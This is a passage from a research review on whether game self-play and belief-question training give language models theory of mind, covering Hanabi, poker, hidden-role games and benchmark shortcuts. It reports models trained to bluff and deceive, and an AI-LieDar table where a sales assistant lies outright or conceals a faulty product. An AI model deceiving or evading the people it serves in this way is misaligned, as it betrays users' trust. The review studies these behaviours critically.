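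The researchers also trained a copy on poker and tic-tac-toe without Hanabi. It scored 80.3% in the cooperative system, and they treat the gap between this and 82.2% as confirmation that cooperative games are necessary. But poker alone reached 81.5%, so the same reasoning would imply that adding tic-tac-toe did harm. Ordinary variation between training runs more likely explains both gaps.

### Tic-tac-toe practice improved Hanabi too

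The game scores are more informative. Simple Hanabi is a slightly larger version with a top score of 6, and Leduc hold'em is a larger poker game with six cards and two rounds of betting. None of the copies trained on either game. The Leduc column shows the average number of chips won or lost per game against a nearly optimal opponent.

| Training | Mini Hanabi | Simple Hanabi | Leduc hold'em |
|---|---|---|---|
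| None | 1.20 | 0.83 | −0.66 |
| Kuhn poker | 1.80 | 1.76 | −0.39 |
| Mini Hanabi | 2.22 | 2.04 | −0.57 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 2.02 | 1.79 | −0.61 |

Tic-tac-toe has no hidden cards, hints or partner, yet practicing it improved Mini Hanabi play about 80% as much as practicing Mini Hanabi itself. Most of that improvement therefore can't come from learning what a partner means by a hint.

Part of the Hanabi result probably comes from giving valid answers in time. An invalid response ends a Hanabi game with a score of zero, and the tic-tac-toe copy still lost about 10% of its Mini Hanabi games by writing too much. Another tic-tac-toe copy, trained without the usual penalty for long responses, lost twice that share this way, and its Hanabi score was almost a quarter lower.

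The poker copy did best at Leduc hold'em, so it seems to have learned something about betting in particular. Its results at Kuhn poker cannot show whether it learned to bluff, because the opponent was a program that played optimally. The program called bets just often enough that bluffing with the jack earned as much as passing, so a model that never bluffed would score the same as one that always did. Only plain mistakes, such as calling with the jack, lose chips to such an opponent. The poker copy lost about 0.04 fewer chips per game than the untrained model. That gap could easily be luck, since each model played only about a thousand games and every game wins or loses at least one chip.

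The copy trained on both poker and tic-tac-toe scored 0.98 at Mini Hanabi, lower than the untrained model. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the copy's lack of cooperative practice. But poker and tic-tac-toe each improved Hanabi scores when the model trained on them separately, so either the two games interfere with each other or scores vary a lot between training runs. If scores vary that much, even the larger differences in the table call for caution.

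Another result complicates the ideal experiment's use of a fixed opponent, which was meant to keep the model from learning from both roles at once. Yuan and colleagues trained another copy of the model at poker against the optimal program instead of against itself. Afterwards it lost every game of tic-tac-toe and scored nothing at Hanabi. Losing every game suggests that it was making invalid moves rather than bad ones. Working alone, it averaged 59.9% on the seven benchmarks, almost the same as before training, so benchmark scores can miss a complete collapse in other games. A varied set of fixed opponents might avoid this collapse while still keeping the roles apart.

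### The evidence for theory of mind

Yuan and colleagues included Hanabi to develop theory of mind, and they report that training taught the model to recognise intentions. Their main evidence is two passages from the reasoning of the copy trained on Hanabi. In a game, after a partner pointed out the copy's only red card, the copy wrote, "Maybe they want me to play this card to the stack?" In the cooperative system, another copy answered a physics question but left out the word that ends the conversation. The Hanabi copy's reasoning raised the possibility that the other copy was unsure of its answer.

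The first passage is the kind of inference Ben makes about his red card. But the researchers don't say how often such passages occur or whether the untrained model writes them too. The second inference may well be wrong, since a language model can leave out a required word without being uncertain.

The researchers also sorted the errors that models made when debating difficult science questions. For the copy trained on all three games, coordination errors, such as ignoring what the other debater had written, fell by 11.5%. Errors such as bad formatting fell by about 7%. A model has to take in what others say before it can work out what they think, so this is modest evidence for game training. It doesn't show which game helped, because that copy trained on all three.

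### Later work on which games transfer

Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, used the same three games as SPIRAL but also had GPT-4 grade the model's reasoning. They multiplied the usual reward signal by a score for how abstract the reasoning was and added a bonus for reasoning that developed over the game.

They also trained models on each game separately. Average scores across nine benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge and programming were 45.9% for poker, 44.9% for tic-tac-toe, 44.6% for negotiation and 47.2% for all three together. Poker's one-point lead over tic-tac-toe again comes mostly from two small sets of mathematics questions. At Truth and Deception, the new method won 80% of games and ordinary SPIRAL training won 72%, but with ten matches each, the difference is less than one win.

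The grading may even discourage reasoning about opponents. In the researchers' example of reasoning that deserves little credit, a player with the lowest card takes the opponent's bet as a sign of strength and gives up. This is at least a crude inference about the opponent. An example that deserves full credit lists cases and computes their expected values, but never mentions an opponent. The bonus has the opposite effect, since part of it rewards adapting to what an opponent does. Feng and colleagues wanted reasoning that carries over to mathematics, which is sensible but different from wanting a model to understand opponents.

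Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GAMESMITH*, include a control that the other studies lack. They used the same larger model to generate three sets of training examples, each with the same amount of text. In the first set, the model played the three SPIRAL games. In the second, it played a much wider range of games, most of them invented by a language model. In the third, it solved ordinary problems in logic, spatial reasoning and mathematics. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 45.5% on 13 benchmarks before training. It reached 60.6% after training on the three games, 62.5% after training on the wider range and 60.8% after training on the ordinary problems.

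On these benchmarks, learning from a strong player's games of poker, tic-tac-toe and negotiation helped no more than learning from how it solved ordinary problems. A wider variety of games did help, and the average rose from 59.1% with 4 families of games to 63.5% with 23. Li and colleagues did not test the betting games on their own. They suggest that the new betting and negotiation games helped with mathematics because scoring them requires arithmetic, which has nothing to do with reading an opponent.

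None of the 13 benchmarks measures theory of mind, but one is relevant to false-belief tests. In it, the model must work out who ends up with which object after a series of swaps. The untrained model got 74.2% right, the model trained on the three games got 90.9%, and the one trained on ordinary problems got 96.9%. Models seem to answer simple false-belief questions partly by this kind of tracking, so better tracking could explain any rise in false-belief scores after poker training.

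### Learning Hanabi from rated moves

Ramesh and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the full game of Hanabi without self-play. They took about 6,000 situations from games played by OpenAI's o3, in which a language model had rated each possible move from −1 to 1. The Qwen model picked a move in each situation and earned a reward based on these ratings, so it got feedback on every decision instead of one result for the whole game.

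Reinforcement learning raised the model's average Hanabi score by 7.5 points, or 156%, which implies an increase from about 4.8 to 12.3 out of 25. The new score is higher than GPT-4.1's and about three points below that of o4-mini, a much larger reasoning model. Supervised fine-tuning on games played by stronger models raised the score by only about 21%. Xiao and colleagues' defender also improved with reinforcement learning but not with imitation.

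The main reported gain comes from a version of Hanabi in which the program works out what every card in every player's hand could still be, given the hints so far, and lists the possibilities in the prompt. The player therefore doesn't have to infer what a partner knows.

Another version is closer to a test of theory of mind. The model has to keep its own notes on what each player knows about their cards, instead of receiving a list. Models do this poorly without training. The researchers found that when the prompt omitted what a partner already knew, models gave hints the partner had already received.

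In the harder version of Hanabi, the trained model's score rose by 6.6 points, from about 1.7 to 8.3. This is the best evidence from any of these card games that practice without deception improves a model's grasp of what others know. The evidence is indirect, because the model might instead have learned which moves are usually good, or how to keep its notes in the required format. Comparing its notes with what each partner could have known would show whether it had learned to track their knowledge.

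### How much mind-reading does a guessing game need?

The Hanabi model also improved at a cooperative game it had never practised. Ten copies of a model each propose a whole number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The players don't see one another's guesses or know how many players there are. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low, and they have 50 rounds to hit the target. The untrained model won 61.0% of 200 games and the trained one 73.0%. A repeat of the test gave 60.5% and 71.5%, so the improvement is very unlikely to be luck.

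Thinking about the other players can help here. Suppose the guesses of ten players add up to 50 and the target is 57. If all ten are told the total is too low and add 1, it jumps to 60. If they are then told it is too high and all subtract 1, it returns to 50, and this could repeat until the game ends. A player who realises that the others are reacting to the same message can break the cycle by keeping the same guess while some of the others change theirs.

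However, a player can also break it without considering anyone else. Suppose each player leaves their guess alone most of the time and changes it by 1 with a probability of one in ten. When the total is 1 short of the target, the chance that exactly one player moves is

$$10\times 0.1\times 0.9^{9}\approx 0.39$$

The group then has a good chance of success within a few rounds, and it can correct itself if it overshoots. The players can't choose this exact probability because they don't know the size of the group, but any reluctance to change a guess will tend to help.

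The trained model may therefore have become more patient rather than better at anticipating others. It also became slightly better at following instructions and improved at answering questions about the order of events in very long texts, from 37.2% to 43.6% on the longest. Those gains are consistent with a general improvement in keeping track of information. Ramesh and colleagues had no comparison model trained on rated moves from a single-player game, so we can't say whether the cooperative part of Hanabi caused the better guessing.

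### Poker players who keep notes

In Yuan and colleagues' version of Kuhn poker, each game is a single hand against a copy of the same model. With no earlier hands to learn from, the player can't tell whether this opponent calls too often, so the training never rewards learning this about an opponent.

*Readable Minds* studied a longer form of poker, without any training. Three copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet played up to 100 hands of Texas hold'em in each of 20 sessions. In half the sessions, the players could write notes and reread them in later hands. A language model graded the notes from level 0, for nothing specific about an opponent, to level 5, for reasoning about how an opponent sees the note-taker. Players with notes usually reached at least level 3, which means predicting what an opponent will do in a particular situation. Players without notes stayed at level 0 in all ten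 sessions.

This perfect split is weaker evidence than it appears, because the grades came from the notes and the researchers did not let the other players keep any. A player that modelled its opponents in every hand would still have scored zero without notes. The opponent modelling was also partly prompted, because the researchers instructed the players without strategy advice to track their opponents.

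Players without notes bluffed in 14% to 20% of hands and players with notes in 16% to 25%, so bluffing did not depend on having a written model of the opponent, as we would expect from the arithmetic of Kuhn poker. Some players with notes did choose which opponents to bluff. One wrote that an opponent called Doyle folds to aggression late in a hand, then bet three times in a row with a weak hand until the other player folded.

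After a player first wrote a description of an opponent, its betting against that opponent changed by about twice as much as the betting of players without notes did at arbitrary points in a session. But of the 56 descriptions that the researchers could check, only 31 were right about how the opponent differed from the rest of the table, which is close to chance. The more emphatic descriptions tended to be of opponents who stood out more. Since all the players were copies of one model, there may have been few real differences to notice.

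## Training on several social games and testing on unseen ones

The models that practised Werewolf, Avalon or Among Us were tested on the same game they practised, so they may have learned only that game. If practising deception teaches a model about other minds, the model should also improve at games with different rules. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, trained models on three games and tested them on three others. The models usually improved on the unseen games, though by less than the main result suggests. Against a new opponent, they got better at catching liars but no better at lying.

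### Six games with a secret

The games come from the collection of 22 that He, Zhou and Sap describe in *SocialGym* (2026).

| Game | Used for | Hidden side | Other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolves | Training | Two werewolves pose as villagers | Four villagers hunt them, and one of the four, the Seer, can inspect a player each night |
| Undercover | Training | Two players have a slightly different secret word | Four players describe their word and vote out the odd ones |
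| Insider | Training | One player already knows the word the group is trying to guess | Four players find the word with yes-or-no questions, then guess who knew it |
| Spyfall | Testing | A spy doesn't know the location that the others share | Three players show that they know it without naming it |
| Resistance | Testing | Two spies sabotage missions | Three players try to keep spies off the teams |
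| Chameleon | Testing | One player doesn't know the secret word | Four players give one-word clues that show they know it |

All six games reward the hidden side for bluffing. None involves negotiation, and none is purely cooperative, although the honest players have to work together. The experiment therefore tests transfer between games of the same broad type.

Some honest roles also require players to think about what others know. A good clue in Chameleon is clear to the players who know the word and unhelpful to the one who doesn't. Alice faces much the same problem in Decrypto.

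### Imitation, then wins and losses

The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning to make Qwen3 models imitate GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and Google's Gemma-3-27B, using only turns from the 292 games these models had won. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model in training took one seat, frozen copies of the imitation-trained version played its teammates, and Gemma played the other team. The reward depended only on who won, apart from a penalty for unreadable output. As in the Diana experiment, the algorithm compared eight attempts at each starting position. The main run had 180 updates of 288 games each, or about 52,000 games.

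For the win rates below, the trained model controls a whole team and plays against Gemma. The rating is an Elo score, as in chess, based on 17 competitive games against nine other models. A player rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the time.

| Model | Training | Trained games | Unseen games | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 29.2% | 19.7% | 922 |
| | Imitation | 48.9% | 32.5% | 976 |
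| | Imitation and reinforcement | 80.8% | 36.7% | 1056 |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 33.3% | 38.6% | 953 |
| | Imitation | 56.7% | 39.7% | 1017 |
| | Imitation and reinforcement | 81.1% | 54.4% | 1060 |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 42.2% | 45.8% | 1008 |
| | Imitation | 61.4% | 48.3% | 1052 |
| | Imitation and reinforcement | 82.2% | 55.6% | 1091 |

The two smaller models matched GPT-4o, which has a rating of 1066. Zhang and colleagues had found that rewarding only wins did not reliably improve play. That reward may have worked here because the models had already learned the basics by imitation, and because each update used enough games to average out much of the luck.

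### How much carried over

Qwen3-4B's 15-point gain on unseen games is probably overstated, because He and colleagues reported results from the point in training where the model did best on those games. When they repeated the run, the model won 81.4% of the trained games, almost the same as in the original run. Its win rate on the unseen games reached 51.4% after 60 updates, then fell to 38.1% after 180, slightly below that of the imitation-trained model.

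Ten further runs used half as many games per update. All ten improved on the trained games, finishing with win rates between 72.5% and 79.2%. On the unseen games they finished between 40.6% and 50.8%, averaging 45.8%. These results come from the end of each run, not its best checkpoint, so their gain of about six points is a fairer estimate. An untrained Qwen3-4B won 42.8% of the unseen games when given a strategy guide written by GPT-5 for each one, only about three points below the trained average.

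The main run also got worse at the unseen games when training continued to 240 updates. Its win rate on them fell from 54.4% to 44.7%, while its win rate on the trained games rose to 85.6%. The whole drop came from two hidden roles. Out of 60 games each, wins fell from 52 to 27 for Resistance spies and from 58 to 40 for Chameleons. In the other four roles combined, wins rose from 86 to 94 out of 240.

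The spies' results had little to do with working out what other players were thinking. They sabotaged 64% of their missions after imitation, 98% after 180 updates and 60% after 240. At 180 updates, they won most of their games by sabotaging nearly every time, rather than holding back at first to win trust as a subtler spy might. A Chameleon that the others catch can still win by naming the secret word, but the share of caught Chameleons that did so fell from 92% to 37%. One said it needed to eat some cheese, then guessed its own clue, "moo".

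Nearly all of the improvement in ratings from reinforcement learning came from hidden-role games. Ratings did not change significantly in bluffing games such as Liar's Dice and Coup, where players lie about their dice or cards and a general skill at deceiving should have helped.

The smallest and largest models also improved at Bargaining, in which two players split tokens and the player with more tokens wins. Accepting less than half gives the opponent the larger share, so a model can improve just by refusing such offers. *SocialGym* reports a tournament in which GPT-4o accepted 22% of these offers and won 76% of its games, while GPT-5-mini accepted 81% and won 56%.

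In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models in six kinds of negotiation and coordination without hidden roles, including price bargaining and scheduling. Here too, training in one kind helped most with others that had a similar structure.

### Catching liars and being one

He and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B against Qwen3.8-27B, which it had never met in training. These win rates combine all six games.

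| Side | Opponent | After imitation | After 180 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Gemma (used in training) | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Honest | Qwen3.8 (new) | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Hidden | Gemma (used in training) | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Hidden | Qwen3.8 (new) | 37.5% | 37.5% |

The honest side improved about as much against the new opponent as against the old one, but the hidden side's 22-point gain disappeared. The model therefore seems to have learned from the reward how to beat Gemma rather than how to deceive players in general. The Diana defenders kept their advantage against new attackers, but those attackers were all the same language model.

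The honest side's gain could come from better teamwork rather than better inference. In Werewolves, the Seer revealed what it had learned in 63% of its speeches and the villagers voted unanimously in 64% of rounds, both up from 35%. In one game, the Seer said that two players were pushing to target Shirley. The other three villagers, including Shirley, repeated this almost word for word, and the group voted out a werewolf.

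An experiment in *SocialGym* suggests that the villagers' success in Werewolves depends largely on sharing information. Without discussion, the share of votes that villagers other than the Seer cast for a werewolf fell from 53% to 40%, about what random voting would achieve. Giving each player a private turn to reason instead made little difference.

Teamwork of this kind doesn't easily explain the votes in Spyfall and Chameleon, where players can't inspect each other. The share of honest players' votes that went to the hidden player in these games rose from 47% to 64% in the main run, and also rose in nine of the ten shorter runs. This is the study's best evidence that the training improved social reading.

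### Fewer plain lies, more false accusations

The next table shows Qwen3-4B's behaviour over the main run. The last two rows come from AI-LieDar, a set of 290 conversations in which an assistant has a reason to hide something, such as a faulty zip on a product it is selling.

| Behaviour | Untrained | Imitation | 180 updates | 240 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden player accuses someone it knows is innocent | 17% | 22% | 34% | 40% |
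| Hidden player states a known falsehood | 20% | 13% | 8% | 7% |
| Player nearly copies an earlier speech | 19% | 19% | 43% | 24% |
| Honest player names the location in Spyfall | 38% | 14% | 8% | 3% |
| Assistant lies outright | 62% | 47% | 40% | 31% |
| Assistant conceals or evades | 22% | 27% | 39% | 45% |

The models moved away from lies that other players could disprove. An accusation is safer than a false claim about a past vote because other players can't check the accusation against the record. Choosing accusations could reflect some thought about what listeners know, but a model could also learn the habit because exposed lies tended to lose games. After reinforcement learning, the assistant mostly replaced outright lies with evasions and did not become significantly more truthful.

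He and colleagues did not give the trained models any theory-of-mind benchmark, but they had a language model label speeches in which a player reasoned about what another player knew or intended. Only about six of the eight such labels they checked were correct, so they decided to report only large differences on this measure, and they reported none. A language model also rated the players' social behaviour, scoring them as better at pursuing their goals but less believable, largely because they copied each other.

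Keeping a secret is a better indirect measure of theory of mind. Across the ten models in *SocialGym*, FANToM scores had a correlation of 0.85 with keeping the secret word out of clues in Chameleon and 0.91 with keeping the location secret in Spyfall. Neither measure had a correlation above 0.51 with tests of general knowledge. Reinforcement learning improved secrecy in Spyfall but worsened it in Chameleon, where honest players gave the secret word as their clue 20% of the time, up from 5%. This mistake also became more common in all ten shorter runs. If the models had become generally better at considering what an outsider knows, both measures should have improved.

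The study does not measure promise-keeping either. In *SocialGym*, models without this training usually kept their word in two games about alliances. After calling on others to vote someone out, a model voted against that player in its own next vote 83% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. He and colleagues included both games in their ratings but did not report whether training changed how often models kept their word.

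### Secret Mafia and Codenames

*MindGames* (Wang, Thöni and colleagues, 2026) analyses the results of a competition at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, covering 944 agents from 76 teams. The results can be used to check whether agents that are good at deceptive games are also good at cooperative ones. The games included Secret Mafia, a six-player game similar to Werewolf, and Codenames, in which one partner gives a one-word clue and the other must work out which words on the board it refers to. Two pairs compete in Codenames, but success depends on anticipating how a partner will interpret a clue.

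Three teams appear in the final rankings for small open-weight models in both Codenames and Secret Mafia. RLGaming came first in both, Corleone came second in Codenames and sixth of seven in Secret Mafia, and Odyssean came fourth in Codenames and third in Secret Mafia. Three teams are too few to show a relationship between performance in the two games. The teams also entered different agents for each game, and RLGaming built its two on different language models, so the rankings compare teams rather than models.

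The rankings also depend heavily on obeying the rules. Illegal clues ended 39% of Codenames games. The top three small-model entries gave illegal clues in 6% to 9% of their games, and the bottom two in about a quarter. In Secret Mafia, the winning small agent made an error in 4 of its 130 games, while at least one opponent made an error in 129 of them. The organisers conclude that the Secret Mafia ranking mainly reflects who survived other players' mistakes.

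The In2AI team used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on Codenames and two other games, playing against a range of stronger models. The model came first overall across those three games, even in the division that allowed models of any size, though it came third among small models in Codenames. In2AI did not enter Secret Mafia.

RLGaming's winning Secret Mafia agent learned by imitating a larger model and kept written guesses about each player's role. Adding these notes before training cut its win rate from 25.0% to 16.7%, and training then raised it to 45.0%. *MindGames* gives no result for an agent with the training but without the notes, so it is unclear how much the notes helped. Phoebus, which won the division for models of any size, did no training. It used one copy of GPT-5-mini to estimate everyone's role and another to decide what to do. This raised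 its win rate from 8% to 75% as a villager and from 25% to 63% as a mafia member, so here too the side that has to detect lies gained more.

### What the models may have learned instead

Better output formatting can explain part of the gain from imitation, which cut incoherent speech from 17% to 5%, but not the gain from reinforcement learning, during which invalid moves in the unseen games rose from 0.6% to 5.9%. That gain could also come from better planning, closer attention to each role's goal or more disciplined voting, any of which would raise win rates in several hidden-role games even if belief modelling did not improve.

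Few studies are designed to separate these explanations. *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap* (Jiang and Wang, 2026) examined 106 evaluations of systems that deal with other agents. Forty measured only whether the system achieved its goal. Just two compared a real person's predicted response to a chosen action with their actual response, and neither involved a language model.

He and colleagues could make a similar comparison by having the trained and untrained models predict every other player's vote. Because the model in training occupies only one seat, they could also train one copy only in hidden roles and another only in honest ones, then compare their predictions in games that neither has played.

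## Training directly on beliefs and perspective-taking

Researchers can also train theory of mind without having the model mislead anyone. They give it stories or conversations, ask what a character sees, knows or believes, and reward correct answers. This training raises scores on the benchmark used for training much more than the fooling reward raised belief accuracy in the Diana task. But the gains often disappear on other benchmarks, and some of the gains probably come from shortcuts that don't involve beliefs.

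### Seven mixtures of three benchmarks

Sneheel Sarangi and Hanan Salam ran the most systematic test, in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*. They used reinforcement learning to train seven copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one on each possible combination of three benchmarks (FANToM, Hi-ToM and ExploreToM), with 900 training questions from each benchmark. Copies earned 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for a correctly formatted one. Sarangi and Salam then tested every copy on new questions from the three benchmarks and on OpenToM, which none had trained on. The table shows the results for four of the seven trained copies, and for the untrained model answering directly and reasoning step by step.

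| Training | FANToM | Hi-ToM | ExploreToM | OpenToM (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, answering directly | 20.5% | 40.6% | 60.5% | 55.3% |
| None, reasoning step by step | 27.0% | 44.4% | 57.5% | 59.2% |
| FANToM | 91.5% | 41.7% | 54.4% | 59.9% |
| Hi-ToM | 18.5% | 82.9% | 56.9% | 59.9% |
| ExploreToM | 14.5% | 37.1% | 85.1% | 60.0% |
| All three | 92.0% | 81.2% | 81.1% | 59.4% |

The trained copies reason before they answer, so the second row is the fairer baseline. Each copy improved greatly on what it had practised and hardly at all on anything else. OpenToM scores stayed between 56.9% and 61.8% across all seven combinations. The test had about 600 questions, so chance alone could easily move a score by two points, and there is no good evidence that any combination helped or hurt.

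Even the jump on FANToM is less impressive than it looks. The questions had two possible answers, so the untrained model's 20.5% was far below the 50% expected from guessing. It usually chose the answer that someone who had heard the whole conversation would give. Reversing all of its answers would raise the score to 79.5%. Sarangi and Salam added true-belief and factual questions to the training data to discourage this kind of shortcut, but the overall score doesn't show how well that worked.

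The gain disappeared when the question format changed. On FANToM's list questions, such as who knows the breed of Linda's dog, the copy trained only on FANToM scored 40.9%, slightly below the 43.0% that the untrained model reached by reasoning step by step. If the trained copy had learned to keep track of who heard what, it should have been able to list the names.

In a later revision of their paper, *Can Small LLMs Learn a Robust Theory of Mind via RLVR?* (2026), Sarangi and Salam report that some gains on unseen benchmarks did appear, but at unpredictable points in training, and that a gain on one unseen benchmark did not carry over to others. He et al.'s hidden-role models behaved similarly. Their win rates on unseen games rose and fell while their performance on the practised games held steady.

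### Why the hardest questions became the easiest

Hi-ToM's questions range from first order to fourth order, and they should get harder as the nesting deepens. For the untrained model they mostly did. Training reversed the pattern:

| Trained on | First order | Second order | Third order | Fourth order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.8% | 48.3% | 29.2% | 34.2% |
| First order only | 75.0% | 56.7% | 38.3% | 27.5% |
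| Fourth order only | 35.0% | 52.5% | 73.3% | 85.8% |
| First to third order | 73.3% | 77.5% | 86.7% | 94.2% |

The copy in the last row did best on fourth-order questions, though it never saw one in training. A model that worked through each layer of belief would have more chances to go wrong with four layers than with one. The copy trained only on fourth-order questions became much worse at first-order ones, although anyone who can work out what Ann thinks Ben thinks Carl thinks Dora thinks should be able to work out what Dora thinks.

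A Hi-ToM story shows how this can happen. Jackson, Charlotte, Avery, Liam and Benjamin are in a cellar with some corn in a blue chest. Jackson leaves first. Charlotte moves the corn to a green crate and leaves, and the others follow one at a time. Jackson thinks Benjamin thinks the corn is in the blue chest, because that is where it was when Jackson last saw it. Benjamin thinks Jackson thinks it is in the blue chest, because Benjamin saw Jackson leave before the move. The blue chest is the answer to any question that includes Jackson.

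Suppose a model always names the place where the object was when the first person left. If the names in the question are chosen at random without repeats, a first-order question includes the first person to leave one time in five, and a fourth-order question four times in five. The model would be right at least 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the time on first- to fourth-order questions, and more often if the object stays in one place for a while. The scores of the copy trained only on fourth-order questions rise in much the same way. The calculation shows that a model can score higher on higher-order questions without understanding nested beliefs. It doesn't prove that the copy used this rule, because many Hi-ToM stories are more complicated than this one.

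Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) describe a shortcut that works even better in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*. The shortcut is to answer with the object's location at the time one particular character left, ignoring what everyone else saw. It answers 95% of all Hi-ToM questions correctly, and 99% of the third- and fourth-order ones. They came across it because their own trained model did better on those questions than on easier ones and gave incoherent reasons for its answers.

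They then checked eight benchmarks for shortcuts by asking a language model to suggest some, turning each suggestion into a simple program and measuring its accuracy. They also looked for telltale wording. Four of the eight had serious shortcuts: Hi-ToM, ExploreToM, FANToM and ToMi. In ExploreToM, for example, a program gets 87% right by answering questions about rooms with the only or most prominent room in the story, and questions about containers with the last container mentioned. All three benchmarks that Sarangi and Salam trained on are among these four, but OpenToM is not.

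### Two studies that found transfer

In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) got more favourable results. They trained five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 Hi-ToM-style questions up to third order and 1,200 from ExploreToM. They trained each model once with reinforcement learning and once with supervised fine-tuning on correct answers without examples of reasoning.

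Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning both improved scores on all the tests. On fourth-order questions, the standard 7B model's score rose from 28.8% to 82.8% with reinforcement learning and to 94.0% with fine-tuning. On ToMi, the only benchmark absent from training, its score rose from 54.7% to 74.0% with reinforcement learning and to 80.9% with fine-tuning. GPT-4o scored 62.0% on ToMi without special training.

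But ToMi closely resembles Hi-ToM. In both, a program generates stories in which people enter rooms, move an object between containers and leave. ToMi also contains factual questions, and about a quarter of the Hi-ToM-style training questions were factual. Zhong and colleagues report that two rules for the factual questions reach 75% on ToMi without tracking beliefs. The trained models may therefore have much less theory of mind than their scores suggest.

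Lu and colleagues themselves conclude that models may be able to solve these benchmarks without simulating anyone's mental states. Even the 0.5B model reached 85.8% on fourth-order questions. The 1.5B model's Hi-ToM score nearly doubled while its responses became 88% shorter, and the smallest models often just repeated the answer in place of their reasoning. The researchers call this reasoning collapse.

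A version of the 7B model built for long texts kept reasoning at length. When the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini this model's reasoning on fourth-order questions, with the final conclusion removed, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 30.5% to 77.3%. The reasoning evidently contained useful information, but some of that may have been the answer itself, since reasoning about where someone thinks an object is tends to name the place before the conclusion.

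Zhong and colleagues provide better evidence of transfer because they trained on benchmarks in which their search had found no shortcuts. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reason before answering OpenToM questions and rewarded correct answers, which raised its score from 46.4% to 89.1%. Fine-tuning on the answers alone reached 83.1%, and reinforcement learning without written reasoning reached 78.7%.

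A copy trained only on first-order questions improved from 45.7% to 74.3% on second-order ones. The researchers also made small changes to the stories that reversed the correct answer, such as replacing "like" with "dislike". On the altered stories, the model trained with reasoning and reinforcement learning scored 8 points lower, and the fine-tuned model scored 17 points lower. So the first model responded more reliably to the details that determine the answer, though still imperfectly.

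### One model, three conclusions

These three studies disagree about whether training on beliefs generalises, but all of them trained the same 7B model with reinforcement learning, so model size can't be the main reason. These are its scores on benchmarks absent from training:

| Study | Trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarangi and Salam | Hi-ToM and ExploreToM | OpenToM | 59.2% | 61.2% |
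| Sarangi and Salam | ExploreToM | Hi-ToM | 44.4% | 37.1% |
| Zhong and colleagues | ExploreToM | Hi-ToM | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| Lu and colleagues | Hi-ToM-style and ExploreToM | ToMi | 54.7% | 74.0% |
| Zhong and colleagues | OpenToM | ToMATO | 67.5% | 70.4% |
| Zhong and colleagues | OpenToM | ExploreToM | 62.0% | 71.0% |

In both studies that trained models on ExploreToM, Hi-ToM scores fell by seven or eight points. The models in the first and fourth rows were trained on similar data, and the results differ mainly in the test used. Lu and colleagues counted ToMi as unseen, but it resembles the training stories. The gain nearly vanished on OpenToM, which has longer stories and whose questions cover the consequences of beliefs as well as locations.

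The last two rows suggest that the choice of training data also matters. Training on a benchmark without an easy shortcut seems to improve scores on other benchmarks, though not by much. The gain on ToMATO, which uses conversations, is only three points. The gain on ExploreToM is larger, but the two rules show that a model can solve much of that benchmark without tracking beliefs. Fine-tuning by imitation on the same OpenToM data lowered the ToMATO score by 11 points, so reinforcement learning generalised better here, as it did in the Diana task and in Hanabi.

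Training on video has had similar results. In *Reality vs Counterfactual*, Hou, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B model to infer people's goals, beliefs and next actions from first-person video. They rewarded correct answers and added a bonus when the model did better with the frames in order than with them shuffled, to stop it from guessing from a single action. Its score on new questions from the same dataset rose from 54.7% to 84.7%, which is about human level. On a different dataset, its score rose from 51.7% to 57.5%, a difference of seven questions out of 120.

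### Writing a rule before answering

SimpleToM showed that models sometimes identify a belief correctly and then fail to use it. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues, 2026) tried to close this gap by training models to write an if–then rule before each answer. In one story, Noor fills a jug with oat milk for a customer, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk while Noor is busy. A suitable rule is that if Noor believes the jug contains oat milk, she will use it to make the latte. The rule connects what she saw to what she believes and what she will do.

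They trained Qwen2.5 models of five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on BigToM, Hi-ToM, ToMi and OpenToM. These are the average scores across all sizes and benchmarks:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training, answer only | 45.5% |
| No training, told to write a rule first | 52.4% |
| Fine-tuning on rules and answers | 61.4% |
| Fine-tuning on answers only | 66.7% |
| Reinforcement learning with free-form reasoning | 67.0% |
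| Reinforcement learning with rules | 74.2% |

The last method also used half as many words as free-form reasoning. However, before reinforcement learning, the models that wrote rules were trained on a small set of example rules written by GPT-5-mini, and the free-form models apparently had no such warm-up. Without this warm-up, the advantage of rules shrank from about seven points to less than one. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the warm-up, and a similar one might have helped the free-form models just as much.

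Training rewarded correct answers and output in the form of a rule, whether or not the rule made sense. The smallest model correctly answered a question about where Noah would look for a sweater after writing, "If Noah enters the patio, he will enter the bucket." GPT-4o-mini became less accurate when given rules from models with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, but rules from larger models usually improved its accuracy.

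The published reference rule for the corn story has a mistake. According to the rule, because Benjamin saw Charlotte move the corn, Jackson will believe that Benjamin believes it is in the new place. But Jackson had already left and didn't know about the move. The rule confuses what Benjamin knows with what Jackson thinks Benjamin knows, which is the distinction a second-order question is supposed to test.

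Oh and colleagues tested their models on new questions from the same four benchmarks. Three of the four came up earlier, either in the search for shortcuts or because scores on them are saturated. The results show that rules are an efficient way to learn these benchmarks, but not whether that learning transfers to others.

### Prompts that ask for another point of view

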